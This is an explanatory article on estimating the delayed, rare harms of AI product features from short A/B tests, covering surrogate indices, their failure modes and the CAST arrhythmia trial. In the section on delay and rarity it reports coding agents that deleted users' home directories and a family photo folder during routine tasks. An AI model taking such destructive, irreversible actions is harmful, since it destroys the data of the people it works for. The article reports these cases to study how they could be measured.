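# Predicting the Delayed Harms of AI Features from Short-Term Measurements: Surrogate Indices and the Surrogate Paradox

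## Short tests and late outcomes

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome to judge a treatment. Medical researchers judge many heart drugs by blood pressure, which responds quickly, because strokes and heart attacks take years to accumulate in a trial. Similarly, technology companies test a new feature for two weeks and infer from ratings, clicks or return visits how users will fare with it next year. The main statistical tool for this is the surrogate index, a prediction of the late outcome from one or more early measurements. Its best-known failure is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measurement but worsens the late outcome.

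Some harms that people attribute to AI products build up over months. Others affect so few users that a test may never record one. It is an open question whether any early measurement could stand in for a harm that is both late and rare.

The measurement window is the period during which an experiment records outcomes. The long-term outcome is the result a decision should aim to improve, and people can observe it only after the window closes. A proxy metric is any short-term measurement that may carry information about the long-term outcome. It becomes a surrogate when people use it instead of the long-term outcome to judge the treatment.

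### An assistant that stops asking

Suppose a firm has an AI coding assistant, a program that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The current version asks for confirmation before each step. The firm has built a version that acts without asking and wants to know whether to give it to everyone.

In a randomized A/B test, software assigns each user by chance to one of the two versions, and the firm compares what happens in the two groups. What it hopes to learn is a treatment effect. For user *i*, write Y*ᵢ*(1) for the outcome if the assistant acts without asking and Y*ᵢ*(0) for the outcome if it asks. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect on that one user is the difference between them, and nobody can observe it, because the user gets only one version. The average over all users is within reach:

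τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the version they received, so the difference between their mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of τ.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ran tests of this kind on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. They varied the underlying language model and how the agent planned and managed memory. Users could rate the agent out of five stars after each piece of work, and the basic estimate of an effect was the difference in mean ratings. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ones, which narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%. This made the estimates of users' satisfaction just after a task more precise, but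 it didn't help predict what users would find in their files in the third month.

Comparing users in the firm's logs who already let the assistant act freely with users who confirm every step is a poor substitute for chance assignment, because the two groups differ in other ways. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users granted it more autonomy. Experienced users probably also write clearer instructions and get better results with any version. This is called confounding: a third factor, here experience, influences both the treatment people receive and the outcome they get, so a plain comparison mixes its effect with the treatment's.

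Suppose the randomized test shows that users of the new version finish more tasks. The likely reason is that the assistant interrupts developers with fewer questions, so they wait less and get more done. The number of interruptions is then a mediator, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. But developers who no longer see each command before it runs may also stop noticing the bad ones. If the firm uses finished tasks as its surrogate, any harm that results is a direct effect, meaning the part of the treatment's effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. Even a large test with a careful analysis of finished tasks would miss this harm.

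The firm could measure late effects directly with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive a change for months or years. For example, it might release the new version to 99% of its users and keep the confirmation step for the other 1% until the following summer. This randomized comparison needs no surrogate if it runs long enough and includes enough people.

### How long tests run, and why firms do not simply wait

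Most product tests are far shorter than that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities who attended a day-long workshop. It puts the typical duration at 3 days to 3 months, depending on how people use the product. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book. The paper also cites an earlier survey, *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019), for the finding that most experiments at thirteen organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Netflix, ran for two weeks or less. That summit took place in December 2018, before today's AI assistants, but the range from the 2026 workshop still includes tests that short.

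At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year. But platforms cannot do this routinely. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 experiments a year, sometimes more, and these experiments must share a limited pool of users. A long test also requires engineers to maintain two versions of the product. If the change is good, people in the holdout go without it for the whole test, which is a loss for both them and the firm.

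Products also usually change during a long experiment. Firms often keep updating one arm, so the final result reflects a series of changes rather than the one they set out to test. This is a particular problem for AI assistants, because the firm may well have replaced the underlying language model by the time a year-long holdout ends. The result would then apply to an assistant that nobody uses any more.

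The workshop's participants all agreed that platforms care most about outcomes over a quarter or a year, and they said the dominant practice is to run a short test and extrapolate from it. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, since somebody who opens the assistant once a month may never enter a two-week test.

### Delay and rarity

A short test can miss this sort of harm because the harm occurs after the measurement window closes (delay) or because few users ever experience it (rarity). Discussions often conflate these problems, but they need different remedies. A longer window helps with delay, and a larger group of users helps with rarity.

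Gradual loss of skill is an example of a harm that is delayed but not rare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates harms that may be immediate, such as scams and leaks of private information, from those that may be gradual, such as deskilling and a loss of critical thinking. Suppose most developers who use the non-asking assistant become slightly worse each month at judging whether a command is safe. After two weeks, the decline would be close to zero in every user. Doubling the number of users in the test would only give the firm a more precise estimate of that small decline.

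A rare but immediate harm appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI released a family of models called GPT-5.6 and users soon reported that a coding agent running on it had wiped their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described how this most often happened in a statement reproduced on July 16 by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. The user had given the agent full access to the computer, with no sandbox (a barrier that confines a program to a safe area) and no automatic review. To set up a temporary folder, the agent tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and it deleted the home directory by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI counted "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare.

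It is hard to know how rare the deletions are, because a handful of reports can't be turned into a rate without the number of sessions, and some victims may never have reported anything. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, gives July 9 as the release date, so public complaints revealed the pattern within about a week. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* mentions that OpenAI had already found the new model slightly less reliable than its predecessor at leaving protected user data untouched, with serious failures uncommon. That finding was right about the direction of the change but did not show how many home directories would be deleted.

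Among the 15,000 people in the OpenHands study, a failure that struck one user in 10,000 would occur once or twice. With ratings for only one session in twenty, the data would probably include neither case, unless angry users were much more likely than others to leave a rating. Very large platforms would have more cases, but they could still miss a large increase in harm. If the old assistant destroys the files of one user in 100,000 and the new one doubles that rate, a firm with a million users in each group should expect about 10 cases against 20. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5, so the doubling would, on average, fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

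A small change to a real incident gives an example of a harm that is both late and rare. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent to tidy his wife's computer, and by his account it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* reports that he recovered them because Apple keeps files deleted from its cloud storage for 30 days and he noticed in time. If the family had first looked for the photographs three months later, they could not have recovered them that way. A two-week test would have recorded a tidy desktop and perhaps a five-star rating. In this version, the deletion is immediate and happens to very few users, but the loss becomes final, and the user learns of it, only after the test has ended.

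Drug regulators faced these two difficulties long ago and set separate requirements for each. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), an FDA guideline shared with European and Japanese regulators, covers drugs that people take for years for conditions that are not life-threatening. It calls for 300 to 600 patients to be treated for six months, enough to observe delayed side effects that occur in roughly 0.5% to 5% of people. Because some serious effects may appear only later, it also calls for 100 patients to be treated for a full year. The total, including people who take the drug briefly, should be about 1,500. The trials are not expected to characterize events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

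If a harm affects each person independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* people show no case is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With 100 patients and a true rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%, which is why a year without a case in 100 patients gives what the guideline calls reasonable assurance that the rate is no higher than 3%. For a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, the chance of seeing no case among all 1,500 patients is about 22%. If the harm also takes more than six months to appear, it can be seen only in the 100 patients followed for a year, and the chance of seeing no case among them is about 90%. So even in medicine, which has long trials and legal duties, the evidence before approval is weakest for harms that are both late and rare.

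### Correlation across users

Adding more users or more weeks to a test is not enough to measure such harms, so one alternative is to track a proxy metric, an early measurement that correlates with the late outcome. Analysts usually find one by looking for correlations across users in past data. This method can be badly misleading, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 experienced users and 1,000 new ones. An experienced user has an 80% chance of still using it in a year and a new user a 40% chance, and the confirmation step makes no difference to either. If 400 of the experienced users and 200 of the new ones have switched confirmations off, 67% of these 600 people will still be using the assistant in a year, compared with 57% of the other 1,400. The gap of about ten points arises entirely because more of the first group are experienced, so a firm that switched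 confirmations off for everybody would not improve retention. The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop broadly expected this kind of bias on real platforms, where people with more free time are both more active this week and more likely to be around next year.

Besides the problem of confounding, a firm can change a proxy metric without affecting the outcome. One participant described teams that know 7-day engagement correlates with 60-day engagement, and then send every user a notification on the seventh day. Engagement at 7 days rises, but its old relation to 60-day engagement no longer holds, because that relation came from people who returned on their own. A change can also move the proxy and the outcome in opposite directions. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People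 search more at first because they have not found what they wanted, and later more of them leave.

Medicine defines its terms more strictly. The glossary entry *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, requires a surrogate to correlate with the outcome across individuals but treats this as insufficient for validation. A drug may work by several mechanisms or have unanticipated effects, so a change in the early measurement may not match the change in the patient's health. The working group therefore asks for a clear account of the mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the outcome. Observational studies can add support but are generally not enough on their own. The group allows exceptions when the measurement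 is directly in the disease pathway. For example, it accepts the absence of hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment, largely on the basis of observational studies.

A surrogate is validated for an outcome when randomized comparisons of the relevant class have shown trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many comparable interventions, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome. Each experiment counts as one data point, even if it includes a million users. The class matters because a surrogate that works for tests of notifications could badly mislead in tests of ranking, according to most of the workshop's participants.

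This definition can apply to harms as well as benefits. The working group lists surrogates that researchers have used to assess harm, including a change in the heart's electrical rhythm that predicts a dangerous arrhythmia. To validate a comparable surrogate for the coding assistant, a firm would need to run a series of randomized tests of versions that ask more or less often. Each test would have to include enough users for the damage to occur, and the firm would have to follow it long enough for the damage to appear.

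## A job-training programme in California: building a surrogate index

A firm that has never run such a series of tests can still use records from a short test of the new version and a longer history of earlier users. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) worked out how to combine the two, and tried their method on a job-training programme whose nine-year results they already had. The paper circulated among economists from 2019 and appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

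Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients in California look for work in the 1980s. In Riverside County, the research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group that could not use its services. Staff there urged participants to take any job they could find. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and then faded, averaging 11.7 points over the first six quarters. Using that 18-month average to forecast the average over the full nine years would have overestimated the effect by more than 80%.

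### Two incomplete datasets

The surrogate index needs two samples of people, and each sample lacks something that the other has.

| | Treatment | Early outcomes | Characteristics before treatment | Long-term outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental sample | recorded | recorded | recorded | missing |
| Observational sample | missing | recorded | recorded | recorded |

For the coding assistant, the experimental sample would be the users in the two-week A/B test. The observational sample would be earlier users whom the firm has followed for at least a year.

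Write W for the treatment (1 for the new version, 0 for the old), S for the surrogates, X for the characteristics people had beforehand and Y for the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is a conditional expectation, which the analyst learns from the observational sample:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome among past users who had early results s and characteristics x. The analyst estimates it, often by regression, and uses it to predict a long-term outcome for every person in the experiment. The estimated effect is the mean prediction in the treatment group minus the mean prediction in the control group.

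That difference equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. The first, unconfounded assignment, means that among people with the same characteristics, the version a person received is unrelated to how they would have fared under either version. An A/B test satisfies this assumption because it assigns people to versions at random.

The surrogacy assumption is that once we know the surrogates and the characteristics, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the long-term outcome. Two users with the same background and the same surrogate values in their first two weeks must have the same expected outcome a year later, whichever version they used. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition for clinical trials in 1989, and it is often called the Prentice criterion.

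The comparability assumption is that the surrogates are related to the outcome in the same way in both samples. If users who finished many tasks in 2024 tended to stay for a year, users who finish as many this year must be equally likely to stay. Every combination of early results and characteristics that occurs in the experiment must also be possible in the observational sample, since otherwise the firm would be extrapolating to kinds of users it has never seen. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

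The proof is short if a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Take the average outcome that people in the experiment would have under the new version:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y | W = 1]

This follows from random assignment. The same average can be computed in two stages, first among people who share the same S and X and then across those groups:

E[Y | W = 1] = E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1] | W = 1 ]

Surrogacy allows us to drop W = 1 from the inner expectation, because the treatment adds nothing once we know S and X. Comparability then allows us to replace what remains with the function learned from past users:

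E[Y(1)] = E[ μ(S, X) | W = 1 ]

The same argument works for the control group. Subtracting its result from the treatment group's gives the long-term effect, so researchers don't have to observe any long-term outcomes in the experiment.

### An example with two surrogates

Suppose the assistant's maker cares about a score out of 100 for the state of a user's projects after a year. It has two surrogates from the two-week test: the percentage of tasks a user finishes, and the percentage of days on which the user opens the assistant. A regression on past users gives finished tasks a weight of 0.5 and active days a weight of 0.2. In the test, the version that acts without asking raises finished tasks by 4 points and lowers active days by 1 point. In a linear model, the predicted long-term effect is each short-term effect times its weight, added up:

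0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.8

The firm would therefore expect its users' projects to score 1.8 points higher. Suppose unreviewed commands also do slow damage that lowers the score by 3 points over the year but doesn't appear in either surrogate. The true effect is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2, so the firm would release a version that harms its users, an example of the surrogate paradox.

Athey and colleagues' main defence is to use many surrogates, so that fewer paths from the treatment to the outcome go unmeasured. In their example of online advertising, clicks on informative advertisements are associated with purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index built on clicks alone would predict sales that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website, which is also an imperfect measure, would probably reduce the error. Similarly, the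 assistant's maker could count how many changed files the user never opened, which might capture part of the 3 points.

### How large the error can be

The paper also derives what happens when the assumptions fail. Let D(s, x) be the gap in expected long-term outcomes between treated and untreated people who have the same surrogates and characteristics. Under surrogacy this gap is zero. Let *p* be the share of people in the experiment who receive the treatment, and let ρ(s, x) be that share among people with early results s and characteristics x. If comparability holds and a coin toss assigns the treatment, then

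true effect − predicted effect = E[ D(S, X) × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (p(1 − p)) ]

If the early results don't help predict which version somebody used, ρ equals *p*, the fraction equals 1 and the whole gap becomes error. If they predict the version almost perfectly, the fraction and the error are close to zero, because the index already includes most of the gap, estimated from people in the observational sample who received the treatment. A firm cannot rely on this for a newly built feature, because none of its past users had it. Comparability then fails too, and the index misses the entire gap, as it missed the 3 points in the example.

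When surrogacy holds but comparability fails, the error is

true effect − predicted effect = E[ (μ_E(S, X) − μ_O(S, X)) × (ρ(S, X) − p) / (p(1 − p)) ]

where μ_E is the relation between surrogates and outcome in the experiment and μ_O the relation in the observational sample. If the treatment does not move the surrogates, ρ equals *p* and there is no error. The error also vanishes if the two relations differ by the same amount for everyone, since a constant cancels when we subtract one group's mean from the other's. The trouble comes when the treatment shifts people towards early results whose meaning has changed. If both assumptions fail, the two errors add up, and they can reinforce or offset each other.

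If the outcome can take any value, then without surrogacy any long-term effect is possible, however large the samples. A yes-or-no outcome limits the possible effects, but in the GAIN data the limits were wide. Using six quarters of early outcomes and treating employment as yes or no, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points if they gave up surrogacy, and between −7.6 and +19.4 if they gave up comparability instead. Assuming that D is never larger than some number *c* narrows the range, but *c* has to come from outside the data.

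The same formulas can be misleadingly reassuring for rare harms. Suppose one past user in 10,000 lost files, half the people in the test get the new version, and early results don't help identify who will lose files. Without surrogacy, the bounds on the effect are −2 and +2 per 10,000. These bounds are narrow only because comparability fixes the average rate across the whole test at the old 1 in 10,000, so in the worst case one group has a rate of 2 per 10,000 and the other a rate of zero. If the new feature causes a harm that no past user ever suffered, the index predicts zero for everyone. Both bounds are then zero too, and the feature appears certain to have no effect on this harm.

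### Predicting nine years from six quarters

To test the method, Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's long-term outcomes and used the rest of its data as the experimental sample. For the observational sample, they took 13,725 people from the GAIN trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and hid who had been offered the programme. In this second sample, they regressed average employment over all 36 quarters on people's characteristics and on their employment, earnings and receipt of aid in the first few quarters. They then used this regression as the index for Riverside.

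The table gives their estimates of the effect on employment, in percentage points. The actual nine-year effect was 6.4. "Plain extrapolation" means assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data | Plain extrapolation | Surrogate index | Standard error of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
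| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of a result that had taken nine years to observe. It predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual gain of $249, while plain extrapolation gave $327. The index was estimated from the other counties' data on how early employment related to long-run outcomes, so it predicted smaller long-run gains than Riverside's strong start suggested.

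The estimate was also more precise than the direct measurement. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, and its rounded results suggest a larger reduction for employment (from 1.2 points to 0.6). The estimate can be more precise because a prediction leaves out later changes in people's careers that are unrelated to their first 18 months. But much of the precision depends on surrogacy being true. In the Riverside data, assuming surrogacy reduces the best attainable standard error to about a third of its value without that assumption.

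The first row of the table shows that after one quarter the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which looked precise but was more than 5 points too low. An analyst at the time would have seen the estimate rise with each new quarter of data, but could not have known where it would stop. The people who chose six quarters could compare the estimates with the actual long-term result.

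The researchers knew the actual long-term outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions. Among Riverside residents with the same characteristics and the same first quarter, long-term employment was still 5.2 points higher for those in the programme, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters of surrogates, the gap fell to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Among people with the same six-quarter history, long-term employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than in the other counties, a difference three times its standard error. The index was still close to the truth, perhaps because much of this difference was similar for the programme and control groups and cancelled out.

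This success may not carry over to new AI features for another reason. The other three counties had run their own versions of GAIN, with more emphasis on training, so many people in the observational sample had been through a similar programme. The historical users of an AI assistant had no such exposure to the new feature, because it did not exist yet.

Athey and colleagues accept that people may doubt surrogacy in any single application. They propose a public library of surrogate indices, where researchers would record the smallest set of surrogates for each long-term outcome that has reproduced known long-term effects across several studies. That requirement is close to the standard for a validated surrogate. If six quarters of work history proved enough for many job-training programmes, it would be reasonable to trust the same index for the next one. GAIN would be the library's first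 entry.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), Bernard, Lee and Wang tested surrogate indices more broadly, using nine randomized trials that had followed people for 5 to 20 years, including trials of cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, they measured the long-term effect directly, then hid the late outcomes and estimated the effect again with a surrogate index. They tried ten versions of the index, from a regression on one surrogate to machine-learning methods that select among many.

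All ten versions underestimated the effect on average. Their mean errors ranged from −0.049 to −0.069 standard deviations of the outcome, while the mean true effect was 0.105, so a typical estimate was about half the true effect. Individual errors varied widely, and some were positive. The standard errors were about half those from the direct measurements, so the gain in precision was at least as large as in California.

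Bernard and colleagues trained each index on the control group of the same trial, so comparability was about as safe as it can be. They attribute the error mainly to missing surrogates, with some contribution from bias in the prediction models. Using every available surrogate instead of the single best one reduced the mean error only from −0.059 to −0.049, so it seems the surveys did not record whatever was missing. They also found no sign that models that predicted individual outcomes better in the control group gave smaller errors in the estimated effect. This matters for technology companies because they can easily measure how well an index predicts next year's retention, and may take a good score as evidence that it will correctly estimate the effects of new features.

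They suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound on the long-term effect. That may be sensible for a charity deciding whether a cash grant is worth its cost, since underestimating the benefit makes it cautious, but underestimating a harm makes a decision-maker less cautious. In eight of the nine trials, the estimates were closer to zero than the true effects, and on average a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would have produced an estimate of about 0.09. If the same shrinkage applies to damaging treatments, the index will greatly understate the damage. The nine trials all come from development economics, and Netflix has made its own check on product tests, but the result is a good reason not to generalise from GAIN alone.

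### Why the data cannot reveal a direct effect

Nobody can test surrogacy in the two-sample design, because a test would have to compare the long-term outcomes of treated and untreated people who had the same early results, and no sample contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove the stronger result that any data the firm could collect in this design are consistent with the method's conditional independence assumptions, even taken together.

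In the coding assistant example, the A/B test yields short-term effects of +4 and −1, and the old records yield weights of 0.5 and 0.2. All four numbers would be the same whether the direct effect were zero, −3 or −30. The firm could not detect the damage in either dataset, because the damage affects only the long-term outcomes of people who used the new version, which the firm has not observed.

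As a partial check, the firm could build an index from the first three days of the test, use it to predict activity in the second week and compare the prediction with what happened. A large error would be evidence against the index. Even an accurate prediction would show only that the surrogates captured the effects that had appeared by day 14, and the harms of concern here appear later.

### Hidden differences between users

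Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment has no direct effect at all. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a simple example. Let U be a hidden trait such as skill, and suppose that

S = W + U and Y = S + U

The treatment raises the surrogate, S, by 1, which raises the outcome, Y, by 1. The treatment affects the outcome in no other way, so the true long-term effect is 1. But skill, U, affects both S and Y. If nobody in the historical data received the treatment, then S equals U and Y equals 2S for all of them, so the index counts each extra point of S as 2 points of Y. It therefore predicts an effect of 2, twice the true effect. This is confounding again, now between the surrogate and the outcome. A new version of the assistant can similarly help a weak developer finish as many tasks as a skilled one without providing the skill that kept the skilled developer's projects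 healthy.

Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a way to correct for such a trait when nobody has measured it directly. They need two indirect clues to it, which they call proxies. One proxy, call it V, must reflect the hidden trait without otherwise being related to the treatment or the early outcomes. The other, Z, must have no connection with the long-term outcome beyond what the trait, the surrogates and the recorded characteristics explain. In the observational sample, the analyst looks for a function *h* that satisfies

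E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[ h(V, S, X) | Z, S, X ]

and then uses *h* instead of the ordinary index to predict outcomes in the experiment. Roughly speaking, Z shows how much of the apparent value of the surrogates really comes from the trait, and V carries that correction over to the people in the experiment. Each proxy must be informative enough for this to work, and both V and the outcome must relate to the hidden trait in the same way in the two samples.

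Hung and Chen tested the proximal index on Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States. The surrogates were earnings and employment in the second and third years, and the outcome was earnings in the fourth. The trial's direct estimate was a gain of $15.30 a week. The ordinary index gave $7.05, less than half, while the proximal index gave $16.43. Hung and Chen argue that participants gave up early earnings to invest in training, and that the ordinary index wrongly treated those low earnings as a sign of low ability.

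The correction made the estimate less precise. The standard error of the proximal estimate was $7.92, more than double that of the ordinary index, so its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes both the ordinary index's estimate and the true one. The proxies are also open to question. Z was whether English was a person's mother tongue, and V was whether they held a high-school equivalency certificate. The certificate could help a person get a job in the second year whatever their underlying ability, and the method does not allow for that.

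Job Corps also weakens the case for the proposed library. Like GAIN, it is a job-training programme with an index built from work histories. The ordinary index did badly even though the researchers had randomly split one trial into two samples, which guaranteed that the samples were comparable. Anyone who had relied on the GAIN result to justify using early earnings for all job training would have underestimated this programme's effect by half.

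The proximal index still assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on the long-term outcome. Hung and Chen state that this effect cannot be identified when no sample contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. The index could correct for differences in skill among the assistant's users, but it would miss the 3 points of slow damage.

### Features that stay switched on

Job training ends, but a product feature usually stays in place after the test used to approve it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the ordinary surrogate index estimates the wrong effect in this case. It estimates the effect of having the feature only during the test, compared with never having it, but a firm about to release the feature wants to know the effect of keeping it.

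Two developers might finish the same number of tasks in the first two weeks, one with the version that asks for confirmation and one with the version that doesn't. The second developer then keeps working without confirmations for the remaining 50 weeks of the year. Any effect this has on their projects comes after the surrogates were recorded, so it cannot pass through them. It is therefore a direct effect, and adding more surrogates from the same two weeks will not remove it. The ordinary index would give the right answer only if the feature made no further difference after the test.

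Huang and colleagues predict the final outcome from early results in a series of short steps rather than one long one. From the test, they learn how the surrogates change over one period, separately for people with and without the feature. They then use the surrogates predicted for the end of one period to predict those for the end of the next, and repeat until they reach the date they care about. Only the last step predicts the long-term outcome.

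For example, suppose the share of commands read by users of the non-asking version falls by 1 percentage point with each fortnight of use. The ordinary index would predict their outcome from how past users fared when their share was 1 point lower. The chain would apply the fortnightly change 26 times and predict the outcome for users whose share was 26 points lower, which is far closer to what the firm wants to know.

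This requires a longitudinal version of surrogacy, in which the surrogates at each link in the chain must capture everything about the feature's past effects that matters for the future. It also requires comparability over time, meaning that one fortnight must lead to the next in the same way in month nine as it did during the test. A gradual, steady decline fits this well. The method would fail if users remained careful for four months and then stopped reading commands, or if damage accumulated in files that no surrogate tracked. Like the ordinary assumption, longitudinal surrogacy cannot be tested directly. The researchers left out some of the surrogates to see how much the estimates changed, and performance got worse as they removed more.

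They tried the chain on two long experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social networking platform, each with more than a million users. They predicted the later part of each experiment from the early part alone, and their predictions had 59.8% less bias on average than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. This is a substantial improvement on common practice, but about 40% of the bias remained.

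### Violations too small to detect

Firms sometimes have more data than the two-sample design assumes. If people join an experiment over several weeks, the long-term outcomes of the earliest participants arrive while the firm is still waiting for the rest. The firm then knows both the treatment and the long-term outcome for some people, so it can check for violations of surrogacy. In a single-author preprint from September 2026, which other statisticians have had little time to examine, Chen studies how often such a check would succeed.

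Chen compares the surrogate index with PPI++, an estimator based on prediction-powered inference. PPI++ starts from the treatment effect among people whose outcomes are known and uses predictions for everyone else only to reduce noise. It does not require surrogacy, but the people with known outcomes must be a random sample of the whole group. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the index may be wrong.

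In simulations where 20% of the outcomes were known, some violations made the index's confidence intervals unreliable but triggered no warning in most datasets. With 10,000 users, this happened when the direct effect made up between 9% and 37% of the total effect. With 100,000 users, the range fell to between 3% and 16%. More data make a given violation easier to detect, but they also narrow the confidence interval, so a smaller bias is enough to make it miss the true effect.

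A real example comes from the Hillstrom data, an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Chen repeatedly hid most of the outcomes at random and estimated the campaign's effect each time. The index had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 7.2% of repetitions, instead of the intended 95%. The check gave a warning in only 11% of repetitions, not far above the 5% or 10% false-alarm rate that an analyst would accept. It did detect the same kind of violation in Criteo's advertising experiment, which had about 14 million users.

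Chen therefore recommends PPI++ for the main analysis and the surrogate index only as a secondary check, and warns that surrogacy may not hold even when the test finds no violation. But PPI++ is also less reliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 Criteo users, few of whom bought anything, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. It also fails if the effect changes during the weeks when people join, because the earliest users no longer represent the rest. Even in an experiment with 100,000 users and a fifth of the outcomes already known, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would produce about two known cases, far too few to estimate the harm or to trigger the test's warning.

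## Heart drugs that suppressed arrhythmia and raised deaths: the surrogate paradox

In the job-training trials, the surrogate index was often wrong about the size of an effect but right about its direction. A surrogate can also be wrong about the direction, and the best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors in CAST who took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

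### The trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), a report on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), gives two reasons for treating these beats: they are a risk factor for sudden death, and ventricular arrhythmia predicts death from heart disease independently of how well the left ventricle works. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats and could use a portable heart monitor to check whether a drug had worked. CAST tested whether suppression would also reduce the risk of dying from an arrhythmia, according to Pratt and Moye in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*.

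The trial began with a run-in, during which doctors tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient, and everyone knew which drug each patient was taking. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies, a drug had to suppress 80–90% of a patient's arrhythmia for the patient to enter the main trial. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the run-in, and 1,727 of them had responded to one of the drugs. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo.

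This design was about as favorable to the surrogate as possible. A drug had already suppressed the arrhythmia of every patient in the comparison, so a failure to control the rhythm could not explain a bad result. The comparison may also have understated the drugs' danger, because it excluded anyone a drug killed during the run-in.

The final analysis of encainide and flecainide covered 1,498 patients over an average of ten months. Encainide was compared with placebo in 432 and 425 patients respectively, and flecainide with placebo in 323 and 318. Journal Watch (1991) gives the total deaths for the two drugs combined, and the trial's own report breaks them down by cause.

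| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators had stopped both drugs in 1989, when an early count showed 3.6 times as many arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests in the treated group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should use neither drug in heart-attack survivors whose arrhythmia causes few or no symptoms, even though the drugs may suppress it.

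It took a large trial to find this harm, even though it was neither rare nor very slow to appear. With a tenth as many patients, we would expect about six deaths among those given the drugs and three among the controls, a difference that chance could easily produce. Judged only by heart rhythm, the drugs would have looked clearly successful in such a trial.

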